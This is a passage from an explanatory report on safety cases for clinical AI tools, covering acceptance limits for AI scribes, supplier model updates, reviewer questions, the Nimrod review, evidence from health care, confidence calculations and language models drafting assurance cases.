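The example also shows how such a claim can go wrong, because its 5% acceptance limit is ambiguous. The paper applies the limit to the difference between the two processes (−0.2%) in one place and to the inconsistency of the new process (2.8%) in another. The new process could therefore pass with inconsistency as high as 8% under the first reading or 5% under the second, and either would be a large deterioration from 3%. Agreement is also a weak substitute for correctness, since it hides shared mistakes.

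Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies of safety cases and structured arguments and found related weaknesses. Comparative claims often relied on a baseline without establishing how safe that baseline was or setting a numerical limit.

A hospital could make a stronger claim about a scribe by focusing on harmful errors. Clinicians would listen to recordings and count the serious omissions in each note, without knowing whether a doctor or the scribe had written it. Suppose doctors' own notes have a serious omission 4% of the time, and the hospital will accept at most one percentage point more from the scribe. For 95% confidence, and an 80% chance of success if the two are really equal, the number of notes needed from each is:

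*n* = 2 × 0.04 × 0.96 × (1.645 + 0.842)² / 0.01² ≈ 4,750

A margin of two points would reduce this to about 1,190, but would allow the scribe 50% more serious omissions than the doctors. The hospital could probably manage with fewer if a doctor and the scribe each wrote a note on the same consultations. Even so, a study this large is suited to a manufacturer or a group of hospitals.

### Updates from the supplier

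A company that supplies a language model over the internet may change it without the hospital's knowledge, and possibly without the scribe manufacturer's. Lee and colleagues warn that this undermines the assumption that a product stays the same after its assessment. The usual rules for updates work only if the manufacturer knows about the update.

The manufacturer should therefore ask its supplier for a fixed version, notice of changes and continued access to the old version while it tests the new one. It can also run a private set of recordings through the scribe every night and compare the results with earlier ones. A set of 300 would quickly expose a large change, such as a new habit of shortening medication lists, but would often miss an increase in serious omissions from one in 500 notes to one in 200. If the supplier withdraws the old version, the manufacturer can't return to it, so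 the hospital's fallback has to be notes that clinicians write themselves.

### Where a hospital may be unable to finish the argument

The pattern needs few structural changes for language models, but several goals now depend on a company with which the hospital may have no contract.

| Part of the pattern | What carries over | New evidence needed | Where the hospital may get stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
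| Goal 1, claim and context | Purpose, patients, users and setting | Behaviour outside the intended use, and a record of the prompt and settings | It may not know which version of the model is running. |
| Goal 2.1, requirements | Hazard analysis with guidewords | Separate limits for serious omissions and fabrications | The manufacturer may report only overall accuracy. |
| Goal 2.2, data | The four properties, for data the manufacturer controls | Test cases that the base model cannot have seen | Nobody outside the supplier can examine the original training data. |
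| Goal 2.3, test results | Independent testing with enough cases | Repeated attempts, and comparison with clinicians where no answer is agreed | The study may be too large for one hospital. |
| Goal 3.1, local hazards | Checks that each note reaches the right record | Local accents, noise and templates, and a route for emergencies | It may not have staff to take escalated calls. |
| Goal 3.2, users | A measured rate of catching errors | Separate rates for omissions and fabrications | Checking may take so long that the tool saves no time. |
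| Goal 3.3, monitoring | Named reviewers, thresholds and a way to switch off | Regular tests for unannounced changes | The supplier may change or withdraw the model without notice. |

The gap in training data is probably the least serious, because strong test results on new patients can make up for much of it. An unknown or changing version is more serious, because the version tested may not be the one in use. A hospital in this position should leave the goal marked as undeveloped and limit the tool to tasks where an error would do little harm, such as drafting appointment letters that staff check against the booking system. Aftab similarly limits the thesis, stating that it does not establish whether its methods apply to agents built on large language models.

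## How reviewers test the argument and how much a finished case shows

A reviewer can see at once that an undeveloped goal lacks evidence. A goal whose evidence does not support it is harder to spot, especially for the people who wrote the argument.

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear regulator, reviewed the safety documents for Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor by examining the claims first, then the arguments, then the evidence. This order makes sense for a hospital too, since nobody can judge a test report without knowing which claim it should support. ONR looked at only a sample of the evidence, because assessing an entire safety case is seldom possible or necessary. A hospital reviewer with two days could trace the argument about the most severe hazard from the top goal down to the raw test results and read the rest more quickly.

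### Five questions and a flawed argument

| Question | A way to test it |
|---|---|
| Is each goal clear? | Ask two people what they would have to observe to call the goal false. If their answers differ, the author should rewrite it. |
| Is the context justified? | Compare it with what happens in the laboratory or clinic. |
| Does the strategy support the goal? | Suppose that every lower goal is true, then look for a way in which the upper goal could still be false. |
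| Is the evidence relevant and sufficient? | Ask whether the result would have been different if the claim were false, then check the number of cases. |
| What would defeat the claim? | List the facts that would overturn it, and go and look for them. |

Suppose a hospital argues that a prostate tool is safe to use there because it is authorised and accurate. The hospital's evidence is the regulator's authorisation and a test report showing a sensitivity of 97%.

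The goal is unclear because "safe" has no criteria and "the tool" has no version or role. There is no written context, so the reviewer visits the laboratory and finds that pathologists open the output during their first look at a slide, although the tool is authorised only for second reading. The strategy also fails, because a tool can be authorised and accurate but still be unsafe if the hospital's software attaches its results to the wrong patients.

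The authorisation supports only the development half of the argument. The hospital relies on compliance, but its claim needs what Sujan and colleagues call a risk-based argument, which shows that somebody has understood and dealt with every relevant risk. The accuracy figure comes from three misses in 100 cancers, so the reviewer can be 95% confident only that the miss rate is below about 7.6%.

A repaired version might look like this:

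- **Goal.** Version 4.1 of the tool is acceptably safe as a second reader of prostate biopsies in this hospital's laboratory.
  - *Context:* Pathologists record a diagnosis before they open the output. The laboratory uses two named scanners. The hospital accepts that pathologists and the tool together may miss at most 1.5% of cancers.
  - *Strategy:* argue separately over development and deployment.
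    - **Goal A.** The tool misses at most 5% of cancers on slides like this laboratory's. *Solutions:* a manufacturer's test with 12 misses in 400 cancers, the authorisation documents and a local test.
    - **Goal B.** Every result reaches the right patient's record. *Solution:* a test with slides of known identity.
    - **Goal C.** With the output on screen, pathologists find at least 70% of the cancers that the tool misses. *(Undeveloped.)*
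    - **Goal D.** The hospital can detect a decline in safety and switch the tool off. *Solutions:* the monitoring plan and a rehearsal of reporting without the tool.

The manufacturer's test still gives a sensitivity of 97%, but with 400 cancers the upper limit on the miss rate falls to just under 5%. The hospital also has to change its practice to match the new context, since rewriting the document won't stop pathologists from opening the output early.

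Applying the third question again exposes another gap. All four lower goals could be true while false alarms sent healthy men for needless biopsies, so the argument needs a fifth goal and a limit on false alarms. The argument now looks less finished than the original sentence, which had the same gaps but no structure to make them visible.

### Leveson's critique

People who write a safety case have little reason to look for facts that would defeat their own claim. The best-known critic of safety cases on this point is Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Her paper *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) uses the term "safety case" only for an argument for why a system is safe. Someone writing such an argument will tend to collect evidence that supports it and neglect evidence against it, a tendency called confirmation bias.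 *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports that researchers have found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to keep this bias out of a safety case.

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) gives the usual reply, that a good safety case must also examine why the system may be unsafe, but this doesn't make authors write good cases. A better reply is that the bias comes from wanting approval, whatever the format, since a manufacturer that fills in a prescriptive form also wants to pass. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a message to an engineers' mailing list, a contributor who knew assessors in both systems had noticed no systematic difference, though this is only one person's impression. The contributor also knew of companies that presented the same case for the same equipment in each system.

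Leveson also stated that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates (quoted in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*). The statement drew attention because it came after the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, while Americans were debating whether to adopt safety cases offshore. It is weak evidence against the method, because drilling for oil at sea is dangerous under any rules and dangerous industries are the most likely to adopt extra safeguards. A fairer test would compare accident rates in one industry before and after it adopted safety cases, though other things would have changed too.

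In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject criticisms that assume engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, but they accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. This concession carries some weight because they work at the University of York, which did much to establish the method.

### Defeaters and independent review

One remedy is to write the objections into the case as defeaters. A defeater is a reason to doubt an argument's goal, its evidence or the step between them. The examples concern Goal B in the repaired argument.

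| What the defeater attacks | Example | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | A pathologist has reported a result on the wrong patient's record. | Suspend the tool, find the fault and correct it. |
| The evidence | The test included no two patients with the same name. | Repeat the test with such patients. |
| The step from evidence to goal | The hospital has replaced the software that links results to records since the test. | Test the new software. |

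The author should record each defeater and the response to it, so that the next reviewer doesn't have to start again. Some doubts will remain. A test of 200 slides can't rule out a fault that affects one slide in 10,000, and the case should state this so that whoever accepts the risk knows about it.

Authors can still choose defeaters that are easy to answer, so somebody else should write some of them. In *NYTimes*, another mailing-list message, Squair (2014) advises treating "the system is safe" as a scientific hypothesis and challenging it with independent methods and evidence before accepting it. For the prostate tool, a reviewer such as a pathologist from another hospital could choose the test slides instead of rereading the manufacturer's report.

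Reviewers also need the power to refuse approval. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists, among published criticisms, the objection that safety cases depend on the regulatory culture around them. If a hospital has already signed the contract and announced a launch date, even an excellent review may not affect whether the system is used.

### The Nimrod safety case

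The Nimrod, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, is a notorious example of a safety case that failed. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire and exploded shortly after refuelling in the air over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe. Design decisions from the 1960s onwards had created the danger, and the aircraft's safety case should have revealed it.

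Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the loss and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to an extract in *Normalisation of Deviance* (London Review of Books). Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". He found that the people involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years.

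In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) identifies four faults in the Nimrod safety case. The Ministry of Defence had outsourced the whole case to the aircraft's manufacturers. The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's base had no part in it, and few knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a slide presentation. 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, were still open or without proper mitigation. The case did not address the lack of a fire suppression system in the compartment where fuel and hot pipes were close together.

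A reviewer can check for each of these faults in a hospital. For example, they can ask the pathologists who use a tool whether they have seen its safety case, and count the hazards still open in the log. A modern equivalent of "safe anyway" is the assumption that a tool must be safe because a regulator has authorised it or many other hospitals use it.

Haddon-Cave also thinks that complex diagrams give false comfort. He has seen GSN charts several yards long. He recommends an article by Tim Kelly, one of the York researchers behind the early work on safety arguments. It describes a goal such as "All identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" that merely directs the reader to the hazard log. The goal looks complete, but the real argument, if there is one, is somewhere else. In the Paige case, the diamonds under the lowest goals at least show where evidence is missing.

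Long documents have the same effect as long charts. Haddon-Cave complains of detail included to justify an invoice, and of audits that check that the paperwork exists but not whether it is right. According to the Hazards Forum's *Risk, regulation and innovation*, offshore safety cases are now 400 to 800 pages long, and very few of the workers they should protect will ever read one.

Haddon-Cave still wanted to keep safety cases. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reports that he calls them invaluable when people use them properly, and that he concluded a competent one would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. He wanted the armed forces to write them in-house, with a major role for front-line staff, and to rename them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the system was safe. One accident can't show whether safety cases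 do more good than harm overall, but it does show that a bad one can be worse than useless, because people stop looking for a danger when they believe an expert has dealt with it.

### Evidence from health care

Habli, White and colleagues (2018), in *What is the safety case for health IT?*, studied how clinicians and engineers in England analyse, control and justify the risks of health IT. They held three workshops with 34 clinical and engineering stakeholders. They found strengths in the systematic approach to managing risk and the involvement of clinicians, but hazard analyses needed more depth and clarity, and organisations gave too little support. They also found a lack of publicly available examples of credible safety cases.

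Workshops are a good way to learn where the people doing the work struggle, but they can't show whether patients came to less harm. Public examples are also lacking, so a hospital's first safety officer has little to imitate and a reviewer has little to compare a new case with.

A later national study, *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, used freedom of information requests to find out whether NHS organisations had the safety cases that the standards require. It did not assess the quality of those cases, and according to the study, having one is not a reliable sign of good risk management. Some organisations had barely adapted a template, failed to update a case after the system changed, or adopted another organisation's case whole. Any reusable pattern carries this risk because it makes copying easier. A reviewer can test for copying by asking which statements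 in the case would be false at a nearby hospital, since a case with no such statements was probably written without examining the hospital it covers.

A well-made case may also reveal a risk that nobody then fixes. *What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety?* is a study of several sites in the Safer Clinical Systems improvement programme. People in the programme thought safety cases had potential value, but senior leaders faced a difficult choice between spending money on risks the safety cases had identified and spending it on other pressing problems, some of which had already hurt patients.

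There is almost no direct evidence that safety cases prevent harm. The FDA recommended them for infusion pumps after many reported incidents, but Sujan and Habli (2021), in *Safety cases for digital health innovations*, point out that nobody had since evaluated whether safety cases had changed the rate of adverse events. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call the evidence for the value of safety cases "poor" and note that it consists mostly of interviews, literature reviews and accounts of successful projects.

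Better evidence would require a large, expensive trial. Suppose a tool seriously harms one patient in 1,000 and writing a safety case would halve that rate. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% significance level, would need about 47,000 patients in each group. In practice it would need even more, because investigators would have to assign whole hospitals to write a safety case or not, and patients in the same hospital are exposed to the same faults in the tool.

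Most other safety methods lack such evidence too, so Habli, Alexander and Hawkins think the useful question is whether safety cases work better than the alternatives, and in what circumstances. A smaller experiment could answer part of it. Researchers could give hospital teams equal time to examine a tool with planted faults, ask half to write a safety case and half to follow a prescriptive standard, and count the faults each group finds. This wouldn't measure how much harm each method prevents, but a method that found fewer faults would be hard to defend.

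### Confidence as a number

After the five questions, a reviewer may still be asked how sure they are. *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument* explains that basic GSN has no way to express the answer. One approach is to argue for confidence in words, separately from safety, as the assurance claim points in the York pattern do. Another is to calculate it. In *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases*, for example, Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina use a Bayesian network (a set of linked probabilities) to work out how strongly someone should believe the top claim.

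A simple example shows the difficulty. Suppose an argument has ten lowest-level goals, all of which must be true, and reviewers are 95% sure of each.

| How the doubts are related | Confidence that all ten goals are true |
|---|---|
| The goals are all true or all false together | 95% |
| The doubts are independent | 60% |
| No two goals can be false at once | 50% |

The same ten judgements can lead to anything from 50% to 95%, depending on which row applies, and reviewers seldom know which one does. If several goals rely on the same set of slides, the doubts about those goals are not independent. The 95% figures are also opinions, whereas the confidence limit on a miss rate is calculated from a count of cancers by a stated method. The calculation also leaves out any hazard that the authors did not think of.

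*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* reports little evidence that any of these techniques would give trustworthy results when ordinary safety engineers use them. Proponents usually offer an example in which the answer looks plausible, and do not test the technique in an experiment or against past cases.

The numbers can still help a team decide where to work next. If lowering the confidence in Goal B barely changes the result but lowering it in Goal C changes it a lot, the team should probably spend the next month on Goal C. But a hospital should not approve a tool just because a calculation gives 96% and the hospital's threshold is 95%.

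### Language models as authors and reviewers

Writing these arguments by hand is slow. One safety case for an air traffic control system ran to more than 500 pages and referred to 400 documents. Odu, Belle and colleagues (2024) cite this example in *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models*, where they tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo could do some of the work. They turned the structure of each pattern into formal rules, such as which goals support which others, then had the models fill in the blanks for particular systems.

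The models could produce assurance cases that complied with a pattern, but they struggled with some finer relationships between its parts and did worse than human experts. Odu and colleagues therefore recommend that people and models share the task. Both models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may well do better. However, complying with a pattern is easier than making a sound argument, and the argument about the prostate tool would still be flawed if it were written in perfect GSN.

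In related work, Shahandashti and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo formal rules and studied how well it could identify defeaters. As an invented example, suppose a case has 200 steps, ten of them flawed, and a model objects to 80% of the flawed steps and 5% of the sound ones. It will raise about 18 objections, eight of them justified, and miss two flaws. The objections could greatly help a reviewer who checks all 18 and keeps looking for flaws in the other steps. But a reviewer who treats the remaining 182 steps as cleared will miss the same two flaws, for much the same reason that a pathologist may overlook a cancer on an unflagged slide.

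Automatic drafting could also have a drawback even if the drafts are good. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins raise the possibility that safety cases work by making engineers understand their system better, a benefit that automation might remove. A hospital could instead have its own staff write the case and ask a model for objections to it. This would save less time, but staff would still think through the argument themselves.

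### How a checklist differs

The Coalition for Health AI's checklist covers five areas: usefulness, fairness, safety, transparency, and privacy and security. It mostly includes points that at least half of survey respondents rated "extremely important". Such a checklist is quicker to complete than a safety case, makes products easier to compare, and helps people remember matters such as privacy that an argument about patient harm may leave out. But it can't cover a hazard specific to one hospital, such as a local program that links results to the wrong records.

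It also does not specify what follows from an answer. In the Coalition for Health AI's illustration, one question is whether the organisation will compare clinical outcomes across groups of patients. The person gathering evidence reports that outcomes are similar for all groups except Black patients, who have more emergency admissions after discharge at the same risk threshold. The reviewer asks how the threshold was chosen, notes the poorer outcomes and marks the criterion "Partial".

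The answer to the checklist question is strictly yes, because somebody made the comparison, but the result is more important. In a safety case, a goal might state that no group has worse outcomes because of the tool, and the difference found here would be a defeater. The author would have to find out whether the tool caused the difference, then change the threshold, restrict the tool's use or explain why the risk is acceptable. A careful reviewer could also reach this point from the evidence in the checklist, and a careless author could still bury the finding in a hazard log.

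A reviewer can use the two formats together, going through the checklist to find goals that are missing from the argument, then using the argument to decide how much each "no" or "partial" matters. Both still need an outside reviewer, but the coalition lets an executive of the organisation that built or bought the tool act as reviewer, and says only that organisations should "ideally" pursue independent review.
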